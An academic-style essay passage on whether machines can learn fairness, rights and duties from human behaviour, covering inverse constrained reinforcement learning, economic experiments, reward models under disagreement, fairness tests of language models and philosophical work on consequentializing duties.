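A learner can also misread behavior that concerns rights. Suppose A never accepts payment in advance from B when A is too busy to do the work. A doesn't want to keep B's money without doing the job, but a learner may conclude that A thinks accepting the payment is wrong in itself. A machine that learned this would turn down the job even when it could finish it overnight and A would have been glad to accept.

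The newest methods need less data but face the same ambiguity. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning has few theoretical guarantees of recovering constraints accurately. Their method learns how the environment works near the demonstrations, generates alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treats these as evidence of what is forbidden. It therefore needs no examples of rule-breaking. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets.

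The method also uses a standard condition for the best choice within a limit. If $r$ is the reward and the limit requires $c \le 0$, then in a simple one-step problem

$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the rate of change as the choice varies, and $\lambda$ is the value of a little more room. Suppose A parks beside B's driveway. If A has no wish to park any closer, $\lambda$ is zero and we can learn nothing about the limit from A's parking. If A parks right up to the edge, the equation fits equally well whether A accepts a limit there or acts on a penalty of $\lambda$ for each further centimeter. Varying the temptation helps somewhat to distinguish the two. With a fixed penalty per centimeter, A would park further over the line on days when space was scarce, whereas A would not cross it if A accepted a limit. But a large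 penalty for crossing the line at all would also stop A, until the temptation exceeded it.

### When a penalty stops working

If constraints and penalties are so hard to tell apart, a learner might do just as well with penalties. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth) shows that this is true for a broad class of constraints. The usual constraint methods learn a cost function $c$ and a separate multiplier $\lambda$, and train an agent to maximize $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the known reward. If the learner can scale the cost function freely, it can learn the product $\lambda c$ as a single function, without a separate multiplier. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which only the penalty is unknown.

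Hugessen and colleagues compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with an established constraint method on five simulated bodies, including an ant and a cheetah, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. A basic version of IRL broke the limits less often than the constraint method. An improved version also collected more reward before its first violation. When 20, 50 or 80 percent of the cheetah demonstrations contained violations, the improved version did about as well as the constraint method or better. Results varied considerably between runs, and the programs differed in other ways, so the researchers don't conclude that IRL is always better.

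The penalty can fail when the rewards change. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an expert chooses a path with a reward of 1 because the path with a reward of 2 is unsafe. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path explains the choice. The table shows the same penalty applied in a new environment.

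| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| After the penalty | 0.5 | 1 | |
| New rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | Unsafe |
| After the same penalty | 1 | 0.5 | |

A learned constraint would still rule out the unsafe path. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids, where they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less reliable. Only the learned penalties led to violations in the new environments. But the constraints needed more data. The theoretical bound on the number of samples was larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when the discount factor is 0.9.

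Hugessen and colleagues argue that their approach loses nothing here, because one can turn the learned penalty back into a constraint for the new task and find a new multiplier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that learning a reward instead makes the constraint harder to generalize. On either view, someone has to decide that the learned function should act as a constraint in the new environment, which makes the disagreement less important for rights. Yue and colleagues knew that certain squares in the grids were strictly forbidden because they had designed them that way, but nobody knows whether the lawn is strictly forbidden for A. If A has a penalty of 13, a machine that enforces an absolute constraint will not cross the lawn in an emergency when A would have run across it.

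### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

Experiments with people can get at duties in a different way. Chen and Schonger asked participants to make a decision that might never take effect. Suppose A decides how many francs $d$ to give to a charity out of 20, and the decision counts with probability $p$. Otherwise the charity gets a fixed amount, whatever A decided. If A cares only about consequences, A's expected utility is

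$$p\,u(d) + (1-p)\,u_0$$

where $u(d)$ is the value of the results of giving $d$ and $u_0$ is the value of the fixed outcome. Changing $p$ doesn't change which gift is best, so A should give the same amount at 1 percent as at 99 percent. This holds for selfishness, altruism and inequity aversion alike. Chen and Schonger prove that it doesn't even require people to maximize expected utility, as long as they prefer a gamble that improves their chances of better outcomes.

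Now suppose A also thinks that one ought to give 10 francs, and dislikes deciding on less even if the decision never takes effect. If A values each franc kept at 1 and a shortfall costs A one eighth of its square, A maximizes

$$p\,(20-d) - \tfrac{1}{8}(10-d)^2$$

and the best gift is $10 - 4p$. A gives 6 francs if the decision is certain to count and 9.25 if the chance is 3 in 16. A lower chance makes it cheaper to do one's duty, because A is less likely to have to pay.

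A person who always puts duty first would also make the same choice whatever the probability that it takes effect. Chen and Schonger model such a person as ranking choices by duty and considering consequences only to break ties. They consider treating duty as a limit on the available choices, as Nozick does, but reject this because nobody can observe an internal limit directly and because it can't account for people who weigh duty against other things. Their test can therefore detect a sense of duty that someone weighs against consequences, but it can't distinguish someone with an absolute side constraint from someone with no sense of duty, since neither responds to the probability.

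In the laboratory version, participants in Zurich decided how much of their money, usually 20 francs, to give to Doctors Without Borders, and sealed the decision in an envelope. A wheel then determined whether the experimenters opened the envelope or shredded it unread. Participants gave an average of 25 percent when the chance of opening was 15 in 16, and 38 percent when it was 3 in 16. The difference in giving was significant only at the 10 percent level in the main regression. The experimenters opened only 71 of the 264 envelopes.

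In an online version, each of 902 participants could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. They gave an average of 18 percent when their choice was certain to count and 27 percent when it had a 1 in 100 chance of counting. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level, although in this version the experimenters could see every choice.

Chen and Schonger checked whether people wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If so, a lower chance that their choice would count should have raised gifts when the fixed amount was zero and lowered them when it was the whole sum, but gifts rose in both cases. People also didn't seem to think less carefully about choices that were unlikely to count. Shredding hides a choice from the experimenter but not from the person who made it, so a generous choice that will probably never take effect may still let that person feel generous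 at little expected cost.

Chen and Schonger see a possible parallel in bone marrow donation. People from ethnic groups whose registered donors are more likely to be called on are less likely to join the registry, perhaps because joining is more likely to lead to surgery for them. The result also affects other evidence about social motives. Many experiments pay participants for only one randomly selected choice, and Chen and Schonger argue that this can make people look more generous than they would if every choice counted.

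The experiments provide some evidence that people care about their decisions as well as the results. But Doctors Without Borders had no claim to the francs, so the participants may have felt a duty to give without thinking anyone had a right to the money.

### Who earned the money

In the usual dictator game, the experimenter hands the dictator the money, and neither player has much of a claim to it. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had people earn the dictator's role by scoring well on a quiz, and these dictators gave less. In a 2002 paper, *Hardnose the Dictator*, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had dictators earn the money itself by answering exam questions. Fewer than one in five gave nothing when the money was a windfall, compared with at least seven in ten when they had earned it. When they had earned it and the experimenters could not tell who had given what,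 more than nine in ten gave nothing.

Inequity aversion over final payoffs can't explain why dictators share less when they have earned the money, because 10 earned dollars and 10 windfall dollars can be divided in exactly the same ways. The source of the money therefore matters to people. But these experiments don't show that anyone respects a right when doing so costs them money, since the dictator's claim to the earnings and the dictator's self-interest both favor keeping them. Dictators who share a windfall only to look decent may feel that earning the money gives them a good excuse to keep it.

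A more informative game would have B earn the 10 dollars and A divide them. A selfish A would keep all 10, an A with a strong aversion to being ahead would give 5, and an A who thought the money was B's would give back all 10. But A might also give back all 10 to reward B's work. To separate that motive from respect for ownership, the experimenter could repeat the game with money that B owned but had done nothing to earn, such as a gift from a relative.

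### Does permission change what A does?

None of these games lets B waive a claim. A consent test would, by varying whether B permits an action while keeping the action's other effects the same. Suppose crossing B's lawn saves A time worth 3 and can do damage worth 5 to B. A normally keeps off the lawn when B objects, the grass is wet enough to be damaged, and the neighbors are watching. The test takes place when nobody will find out what A does.

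| Why A normally keeps off | B permits it, but crossing does damage | B objects, but crossing does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Respects B's right | Crosses | Keeps off |
| Cares about B's losses as much as A's own | Keeps off | Crosses |
| Fears getting caught | Crosses | Crosses |
| Strongly dislikes walking on lawns | Keeps off | Keeps off |

The four motives lead to four different patterns, but they look the same in the normal case, so both situations are needed to tell them apart. In everyday life, B's permission usually also means that B doesn't expect much damage and won't call the police. A learner that only saw A cross after B agreed could not tell whether the permission, the expected damage or the police had mattered to A.

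The pattern in the first row could also come from a general habit of doing what B wants. To rule that out, the experimenter could have B object to something that is A's own business, such as the color of A's fence. Respecting B's rights would not require A to comply. If A respects rights, A should also stay off B's lawn when the permission comes from C, or when B gave it only because A threatened B. A may stay off even after B freely agrees, out of politeness or concern for the grass, so a change in A's behavior is more informative than no change.

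The consent test can show that A's restraint depends on B's claim and on B's power to waive it, but not whether a large enough gain would lead A to violate the claim. An A with a penalty of 13 for crossing without permission would behave exactly like the A in the first row, and only a larger gain from crossing could distinguish the two.

For many purposes, a machine acting for A would not need to know whether A respects B's rights or just has a strong preference against crossing B's land without permission. People usually give permission in words, so it is easier to observe than a belief or a motive, and a machine that has learned that A crosses whenever B agrees can ask B. But if B says no and A would gain more by crossing than A has ever passed up, the machine can't tell from A's past choices whether A would still refuse to cross.

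## Do judgments by people with no stake reveal fairness better?

When A stays off B's lawn, an observer always has to ask what A would have gained by crossing it. A learner could avoid much of this problem by studying people who have nothing to gain. Suppose C, who knows neither A nor B, decides how the two should split 10 dollars. If C gives them 5 dollars each, C isn't doing it to avoid a refusal, repay a favor or close a gap between C and anyone else. C may still want to look good, but the learner doesn't have to separate C's self-interest from C's concern for others, which it had to do for the players that Villin and Dimitrakakis studied.

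### One drink for two guests

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) applied inverse reinforcement learning to decisions of this kind. Participants imagined managing a hotel and chose one of four drinks to serve to two guests, who had each scored every drink by how much they would enjoy it. The table shows one of the choices.

| Drink | Score from the less happy guest | Score from the happier guest | Rule that favors it |
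|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | Make the guests equally happy |
| Second | 5 | 8 | Do the best for the less happy guest |
| Third | 4 | 11 | Maximize the total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | Make one guest as happy as possible |

Each participant made 20 choices. In most of them a single drink was best by several rules, so the researchers inferred the rules from the whole set with a Boltzmann model:

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_q \theta_q F_q(o)\Big)$$

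Here $F_q(o)$ is how well drink $o$ does under rule $q$ compared with the best drink available, and $\theta_q$ is the weight the person puts on that rule. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

*Maximin*, the rule of doing the best for the less happy guest, had the largest weight for 83 percent of the 36 people in the basic version. The figure was 63 percent when a robot was to serve the drink, 83 percent when the robot's guests were friends, and 71 percent when they were strangers. None of these differences was statistically significant. Weights learned from half the people and half the choices predicted the other people's decisions in the other choices 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When participants could serve the same guests two or three drinks in a row, they seemed to keep a running total and favor whichever guest was behind.

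The weights probably make people look more single-minded than they were. When Gates and colleagues pooled everyone's choices in the basic version, maximin got a weight of exactly 1 and the other rules got zero. But because the weights must add up to 1, the model can't raise all of them to represent someone who chooses very consistently. Someone who chose the second drink in the table every time would get a weight of 1 on maximin, yet the model would still give that choice a probability of only a third. A person who also cared somewhat about the total could easily get the same weights. In a separate analysis, people's choices matched the total and equality rules much better than random choices would have.

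In another version, participants were told that they would be one of the two guests, without knowing which. Maximin was the best fit for only 48 percent of them, and the rule of making one guest as happy as possible was the best fit for 27 percent. Their explanations sounded more like gamblers' reasoning. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", whereas people in the other versions more often used words like "fair" and "balanced". The overall difference between versions was again not significant, but the explanations suggest that even an imaginary stake can change how people think.

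Judgments by people with no stake also depend on the task. Gates and colleagues discuss an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe in which such people divided several items among three others. In one problem, participants favored a division worth 45 to each person over one worth 48, 60 and 52, which was better for everyone and ranks higher under maximin. Adding up the values of the items may have been too difficult, or people may care more about equality when they hand out objects than when they choose a shared drink.

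The hotel task was also designed to leave out need, merit and past favors. If one guest had paid for both drinks, or the manager had promised that guest a particular drink, maximin might have fit much worse.

### Learning from expert decisions

Organizations make and record many decisions about other people. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness. They use a program called FairIRL to try to infer from such records how much the decision-maker values accuracy and various kinds of fairness between groups.

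Two common measures of group fairness are *demographic parity*, which holds when each group has the same acceptance rate, and *equal opportunity*, which holds when qualified people in each group have the same acceptance rate. With these two measures, the reward function is

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{accuracy}} + w_2 R_{\text{parity}} + w_3 R_{\text{opportunity}}$$

The first term is the share of correct decisions. Each of the other terms is the negative of the gap between the groups. If a board accepts 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, $R_{\text{parity}}$ is −0.2.

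FairIRL first scores the expert's decisions on twelve measures, which include accuracy, the gaps between groups and each group's acceptance rates. It then scores a random decision rule and searches for the weights on these measures that give the expert the largest lead over that rule. Next it computes the decision rule that does best under those weights, adds it to the set of comparison rules and searches for new weights that put the expert ahead of every rule in the set. It stops when one of these rules has almost the same scores as the expert. The last set of weights is its estimate of what the expert values.

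The program also has to allow for what the expert couldn't know. An admissions board can't see which applicants will graduate, but the records may show it later. A learner that used those records would infer that the board had rejected some future graduates on purpose. Blandin and Kash therefore don't let FairIRL's own decision rules use the true outcome either.

FairIRL was tested on four "experts", which were algorithms with known fairness goals. In the Adult dataset, the task was to predict people's incomes, and the groups were white and non-white people. FairIRL put a large weight on demographic parity for the algorithm designed to achieve it, and on equal opportunity for the algorithm designed for that. The third algorithm tried to equalize two kinds of error rate between groups. FairIRL had no single measure for this goal, but the weights of the two measures that make it up stood out.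 The fourth kept prediction errors within a limit for every group, and its weights showed no clear pattern.

The more interesting tests applied the learned weights to new populations. FairIRL learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts in the ACSIncome dataset, then used them to build a decision rule for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. This rule generally came closer to an expert trained in Mississippi than a program that copied the Massachusetts decisions did. FairIRL also applied weights from the Adult data to Boston Housing, where the task is to predict whether homes in a district are valuable and the groups depend on the district's share of Black residents. Copying was impossible here because the two datasets describe different things. For the first two experts, the new rules performed much like algorithms trained on the housing data with the same fairness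 goals. The weights from the other two transferred less well, but still reasonably.

These results show that a learner with suitable measures can transfer a fairness goal to a new setting, which imitation often can't do. But they involved no human decisions, and FairIRL can weigh only the measures it has. For example, it can't directly represent predictive parity, which holds when the people accepted from each group are equally likely to be qualified. Suppose an admissions board reserves places for applicants from a poor district because it promised to. If most of these applicants belong to the group with the lower acceptance rate, keeping the promise will narrow the gap in acceptance rates. FairIRL may then infer that the board values demographic parity and recommend the same policy to a board that made no such promise.

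Having the right measures isn't always enough either. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, and a board accepts 40 qualified people from each. Both demographic parity and equal opportunity hold, so the decisions don't show which one the board values. In another town, 60 applicants in one group are qualified and 30 in the other. A board that values equal opportunity could accept 48 and 24, which is 80 percent of the qualified people in each group, while one that values demographic parity would have to accept the same number from both. Blandin and Kash acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. They also acknowledge that FairIRL may learn an expert's biases along with the expert's sense of fairness.

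### How a decision-maker adds up welfare

Group measures don't record how much each person gains or loses. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, instead assume that the learner knows every decision's value to each person affected, and ask how the decision-maker combines those values. They consider a family of formulas called *power means*:

$$M(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

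Here $u_i$ is the value to person $i$, $w_i$ is the weight on that person, and $p$ determines how much the worse-off count. If $p$ is 1, the formula is a weighted average, so only the total matters when the weights are equal. As $p$ falls toward minus infinity, the formula approaches maximin. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, where a weighted product replaces it.

Suppose an official can choose a policy worth 2 to A and 8 to B, or one worth 4 to each. With equal weights, the two are tied at $p = 0$, so if the official picks 4 each, $p$ must be below zero. If the official also picks 4 each over a policy worth 3 to A and 8 to B, the range narrows to $p$ below about −1.9.

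If the weights are unknown, the first choice could reflect favoritism toward A instead of concern for the worse-off. An official who cares only about the weighted total, but gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, values the unequal policy at 3.8 and so also picks 4 each. A learner can tell the two motives apart by observing a choice between 4 each and an unequal policy that gives 8 to A and 2 to B. The official who favors A will choose the unequal policy.

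Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a learner needs a manageable number of such comparisons. If each person's weight is known, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of people affected, so going from 10 people to 1,000 requires two or three times as many comparisons. If the weights are unknown, the same increase requires about 300 times as many. If random errors make a quarter of the recorded choices wrong, the learner needs about four times as much data.

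The theorems guarantee that the learned formula will predict further choices of the same kind almost as well as any power mean could, but not that it has the right $p$. In simulations with pairwise choices and a true $p$ of −1.62, the estimates of $p$ varied considerably, probably because changing a negative $p$ makes little difference to most choices. A formula could therefore predict an official's ordinary decisions well and still be wrong about a policy that leaves one person destitute.

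The simulations used realistic values for 18 people connected with a food charity, including donors, volunteers and staff. But Pardeshi and colleagues generated the decisions from a power mean, so the learner again had the correct family of formulas. Real decisions might not fit any formula in that family. A power mean always rises when everyone gains, so no power mean would favor 45 each over 48, 60 and 52, as Herreiner and Puppe's participants did. A power mean also can't distinguish a policy that gives B what B earned from one that gives B the same amount as a gift.

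The learner must also know what each policy is worth to each person. Gates and colleagues could print these values on the screen, but a machine would often have to infer them from the ambiguous behavior of the recipients, who have a stake in the outcome even when the decision-maker doesn't.

### What happens when judges disagree

Reward models usually learn from the verdicts of many people. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write as

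$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the scores of the two responses. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a $\beta$ of 1. If 80 percent of judges prefer $a$, its score is higher than that of $b$ by the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4.

The formula treats the verdicts as noisy reports of a single set of values. But a verdict may depend on who the judge is, what they know or how they understood the instructions, and the reward model usually doesn't receive this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information *hidden context*. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and 80 percent of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The table adds invented numbers for how much each group values a mention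 of the grant.

| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average | Share who want it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant matters a lot | −1 | 20 | 3.2 | 20% |
| The grant hardly matters | −1 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 20% |

The judges' comparisons are identical in the two rows, so in both the reward model scores leaving out the grant 1.4 higher than mentioning it, even though mentioning it is better on average in the first row. More comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons can't in general show which option has the highest average value. This is a serious problem for fairness because the comparisons don't record how much is at stake for the minority.

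With more than two options, a reward model doesn't necessarily follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by how often each one beats the others on average, as a voting rule called the *Borda count* does. Suppose judges compare three ways to divide a bonus: equally, by need, or by effort. Sixty percent prefer equal shares to need and need to effort. The other 40 percent prefer need to effort and effort to equal shares. On average, equal shares win 60 percent of their comparisons, need wins 70 percent, and effort wins 20 percent. The reward model therefore puts need first, although most judges prefer equal shares. If the judges hadn't been asked about effort, the model would have put equal shares first.

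Pooling also hides why people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer to split $10 equally between A and B, and 40 prefer to give A $7 and B $3. All of them could know that A did 70 percent of the work, but 60 think partners should share equally. Or they could all think pay should match each partner's share of the work, but only 40 know who did what. In both cases, the reward model scores the equal split about 0.4 higher. Telling all the judges who did what would change nothing in the first case, but in the second all 100 would choose the 7–3 split.

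Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of one. They tested this on verdicts from judges who had rated some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labeling which verdicts were which. The estimates reflected the conflict. In one version, the responses accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both kinds of verdict, compared with 77 to 89 percent when it was trained on only one. The researchers then scored each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the best version scored the harmful answer above the safe one 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a standard reward model. Designers can use a wide range as a sign that judges disagree, but they would still have to find out whether the disagreement is about values or facts.

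A reward model's scores depend on more than the judges' verdicts. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of language model affects which values the reward model favors. They had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about fairness higher than those built on Google's Gemma did. The clearest difference was that the Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based models scored words about love and friendship higher. This difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same human preferences. If a reward model gives fairness a high score, some of that score may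 come from text the language model was trained on before any judge was involved.

### Rewording the question

Recent tests show that reward models have learned a good deal about fairness, but their answers can depend heavily on how someone asks. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 reward models and examined five in detail. On questions about justice, the five scored the more reasonable of two statements higher 84 to 91 percent of the time. On questions about duties, they picked out the reasonable excuse 86 to 94 percent of the time. They also did well at preferring actions that followed a social norm that the prompt didn't state.

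Rewording the prompt also made a large difference on another set of questions, about everyday morality. One of the strongest models, INF-ORM-70B, picked the acceptable action 39 percent of the time with the original prompt and 99.6 percent of the time when the prompt included an explicit instruction. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model preferred unacceptable actions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that averages could hide opposite biases. One model appeared neutral about stereotypes overall because it favored stereotypes about gender and jobs but avoided those about race and religion.

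The answers of language models trained with such rewards also depend on which question is asked. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same problems that 150 people had answered. Four pirates had divided ten items, and each participant played one of them. Some were asked whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to swap it for another pirate's. People called their share acceptable 73 percent of the time but declined to swap only 31 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 called its share acceptable 25 percent of the time and declined to swap 46 percent of the time. The written reasoning of three models helps explain such shifts. When the question was about acceptability, the reasoning was mostly about whether the model had a quarter of the total value or whether anyone had a better share. When the question was about swapping, it was mostly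 about what the model would gain, unless nobody had a better share.

Most of the models were stricter than people about what counted as fair, and most never made swaps that helped another pirate but left them worse off, as people sometimes did. Whoever answered these questions had an imaginary stake, so a model might answer differently when judging for others. Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One learned to give the most common answer without distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. Han and colleagues think the available human data are too limited for this kind of training.

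Other experiments vary the instructions, the mood or how much the model must give up to act fairly. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that language models often show a strong preference for fairness in dictator games, but that their standing instructions significantly change their behavior. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model Qwen3 refused more unfair ultimatum offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do. *Outraged AI* (2025) has models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The models can then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. The paper concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. Since the model itself hasn't been treated unkindly, its willingness to give up points is evidence about third-party punishment but not about returning harm for harm.

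Language models' judgments about rights also depend on how the question is asked. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) finds that models accept limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish. The question's format also changes the results, and fairly simple changes to the prompt can make a model much more willing to endorse restrictions. Models accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. A person's rights shouldn't depend on the language in which someone asks about them, so at least some of these answers don't track rights reliably.

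### What people endorse and what moves them

A reward model that perfectly reproduced its judges' verdicts would still have learned only what they endorse, which may differ from what motivates their own choices. As a judge, C might split 10 dollars equally between A and B, but then keep 7 of 10 dollars when playing a dictator game. A learner that relied on the verdict would mispredict C's choice in the game, and one that relied on the game might wrongly infer that C considers a 7–3 split fair.

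There are good reasons to prefer the judgments of people with no stake when a machine has to act for several people. Gates and colleagues point to evidence that a personal stake biases people's ideas of what is fair. They asked what a decision-maker should do because they wanted to know how people would like leaders and machines to behave. Someone who keeps 7 dollars may still want a judge or a hospital to treat people equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based alignment, likewise argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than anyone's raw preferences.

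The objection is that people give up nothing when they make these judgments. The hotel managers received the same kind of payment whichever drink they chose, and Gates and colleagues note that people are known to behave differently when money depends on their choices. Chen and Schonger's participants gave more to charity when their choice was unlikely to count, and a purely hypothetical verdict has no chance of counting. Someone who says that A should help B move furniture every Saturday doesn't have to do the work, so a machine that learned from such verdicts might hold A to duties that hardly anyone accepts in practice.

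Researchers could give people a stake in their verdicts by having them choose a rule for dividing real money before they know which share they will get. But a cautious person might choose equal shares only for fear of getting a small one, and the observer would have to separate that fear from a concern for fairness. A better check might be to ask the same people for an impartial verdict and then give them a real choice with the same payoffs. If the two differ, the machine's designers would at least know they have to decide which one it should follow.

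Even sincere verdicts from impartial judges are of limited use for rights. They could teach a machine that A needs B's permission to cross B's lawn, but the machine would still have to get that permission from B, even if a thousand judges said A could cross.

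## Do preferences over whole histories solve the problem in practice?

Preferences over whole histories can include fairness, rights and duties, since a history can record whether B gave permission or did A a favor. Russell's "complete futures" leave out what has already happened, which matters because A can rank the same futures differently after a favor than after an insult. It is much less clear that a learner could find A's ranking among all the possible rankings of whole histories.

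### Writing duties as rankings

Philosophers have studied this kind of translation for decades. *Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many people reject it because they think it can be wrong to break a promise even when the results would be good. To *consequentialize* their view is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism approve and condemn the same acts they do. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant as part of the outcome. A broken promise then becomes a bad consequence. If the theory forbids breaking promises absolutely, any outcome with a broken promise ranks below every outcome without one. Similarly, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* restates an absolute ban on lying as, roughly,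 the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

A ranking that treats every broken promise as equally bad misses the side constraint against breaking one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one himself. Most people think Abe should keep his promise, but under this ranking he should break it, because two broken promises are worse than one.

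The usual solution gives each person a separate ranking of histories. Abe ranks a history in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above one in which he breaks his and they keep theirs, while a bystander may rank them the other way round. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that personal rankings account for constraints more plausibly than the usual side-constraint view. Timing can also matter. Suppose Abe could avoid breaking two promises next month by breaking one today. A ranking that only counts his broken promises favors breaking the one today. To forbid that, the ranking must give special weight to what Abe does now. A history therefore has to record who did what and when, and the ranking may have to change with the person and the date.

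The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a mechanical way to construct such a ranking, which it calls the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. The procedure ranks the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every available act that the theory forbids. One can follow it without understanding why the acts are right or wrong. Similarly, one could restate utilitarianism as a theory about respect for humanity by assuming that an act shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most pleasure. Agreement about which acts are right therefore doesn't establish what makes them right, just as A's choices don't establish A's motives.

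The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites duties as rankings so that he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. A machine would need something similar, since it will often be unsure whether A made a promise or who owns a lawn. But absolute duties are hard to handle this way. If lying is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion chance of lying outweighs any finite benefit, so the machine could hardly say anything.

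Critics object that the translation gives the wrong explanation. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if broken promises are bad, that is because breaking a promise is wrong, and not the reverse. Christopher Howard argues that a personal ranking turns concern for a victim into a self-centered wish to avoid doing wrong oneself. One reply, given in the encyclopedia entry, is that respect for the victim can explain why a person should prefer not to be the one who does the harm.

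Even if both sides recommend the same acts, this dispute matters once A can delegate to a machine. If A only wants to avoid breaking promises personally, the machine could break one on A's behalf without violating that preference. If A keeps promises because of what B is owed, the machine has to keep them too. A record of A's behavior from before A had a machine fits both motives.

### What a single ranking cannot express

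Brown argues that some moral views cannot be translated this way. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is a single complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, and that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

*Agent neutrality* requires that the same choices be right for any two people who face the same possible outcomes. Abe's duty to keep his own promise violates this. Preference learning doesn't need agent neutrality, because it assumes that two people, A and B, will have different rankings. But Brown's analysis shows that when each person follows a personal ranking, their choices don't determine how an outcome's value for A compares with its value for B. One could move all of B's values up or down relative to A's without changing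 what either of them does. A machine that has to choose between helping A and helping B needs this comparison and must get it from something other than their choices.

*No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one available act is always right. Suppose A has promised the same Saturday to B and to C. On some absolutist views, A does wrong whichever promise A keeps. A ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, so it can't represent a case in which every option is wrong. One proposed solution is a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. If A keeps the promise to B, a learner with an ordinary ranking may correctly infer that A put B's claim first, but it can't represent A's belief that breaking the promise to C was still wrong.

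*Dominance* requires that if one option is right and another is wrong, the second can't be right in any other situation where the first is available. Brown gives the example of a theory that permits any option producing at least 80 percent of the highest total well-being available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the one worth 80 is wrong, because 80 percent of 120 is 96. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the one worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 was available and right both times, so no fixed ranking can give these verdicts.

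A similar problem arises with generosity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Intuitively, A may take the aspirin or give it away. Some consequentialists allow both by ranking outcomes twice, by what is best overall and by what is best for everyone except A. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both rankings. If A gives the aspirin away, a learner with a single ranking will infer that A preferred to, but not whether A saw it as a duty or an optional kindness. A machine that then gave away all of A's aspirin would be treating one kind act as an obligation.

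Brown considers these limits good news for consequentialism, because a theory that could match every moral view would have no content. Preferences over histories could lack content for the same reason. If a person's ranking may depend on anything, including the person, the date and the available options, some ranking will fit any behavior.

### A utility function for any behavior

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has described a simple way to construct such a ranking. Let $h$ be the history up to some choice, $a$ an action, and $\pi(h)$ the action that the agent in fact takes after that history. Then define

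$$U(h,a) = 1 \ \text{ if } a = \pi(h), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

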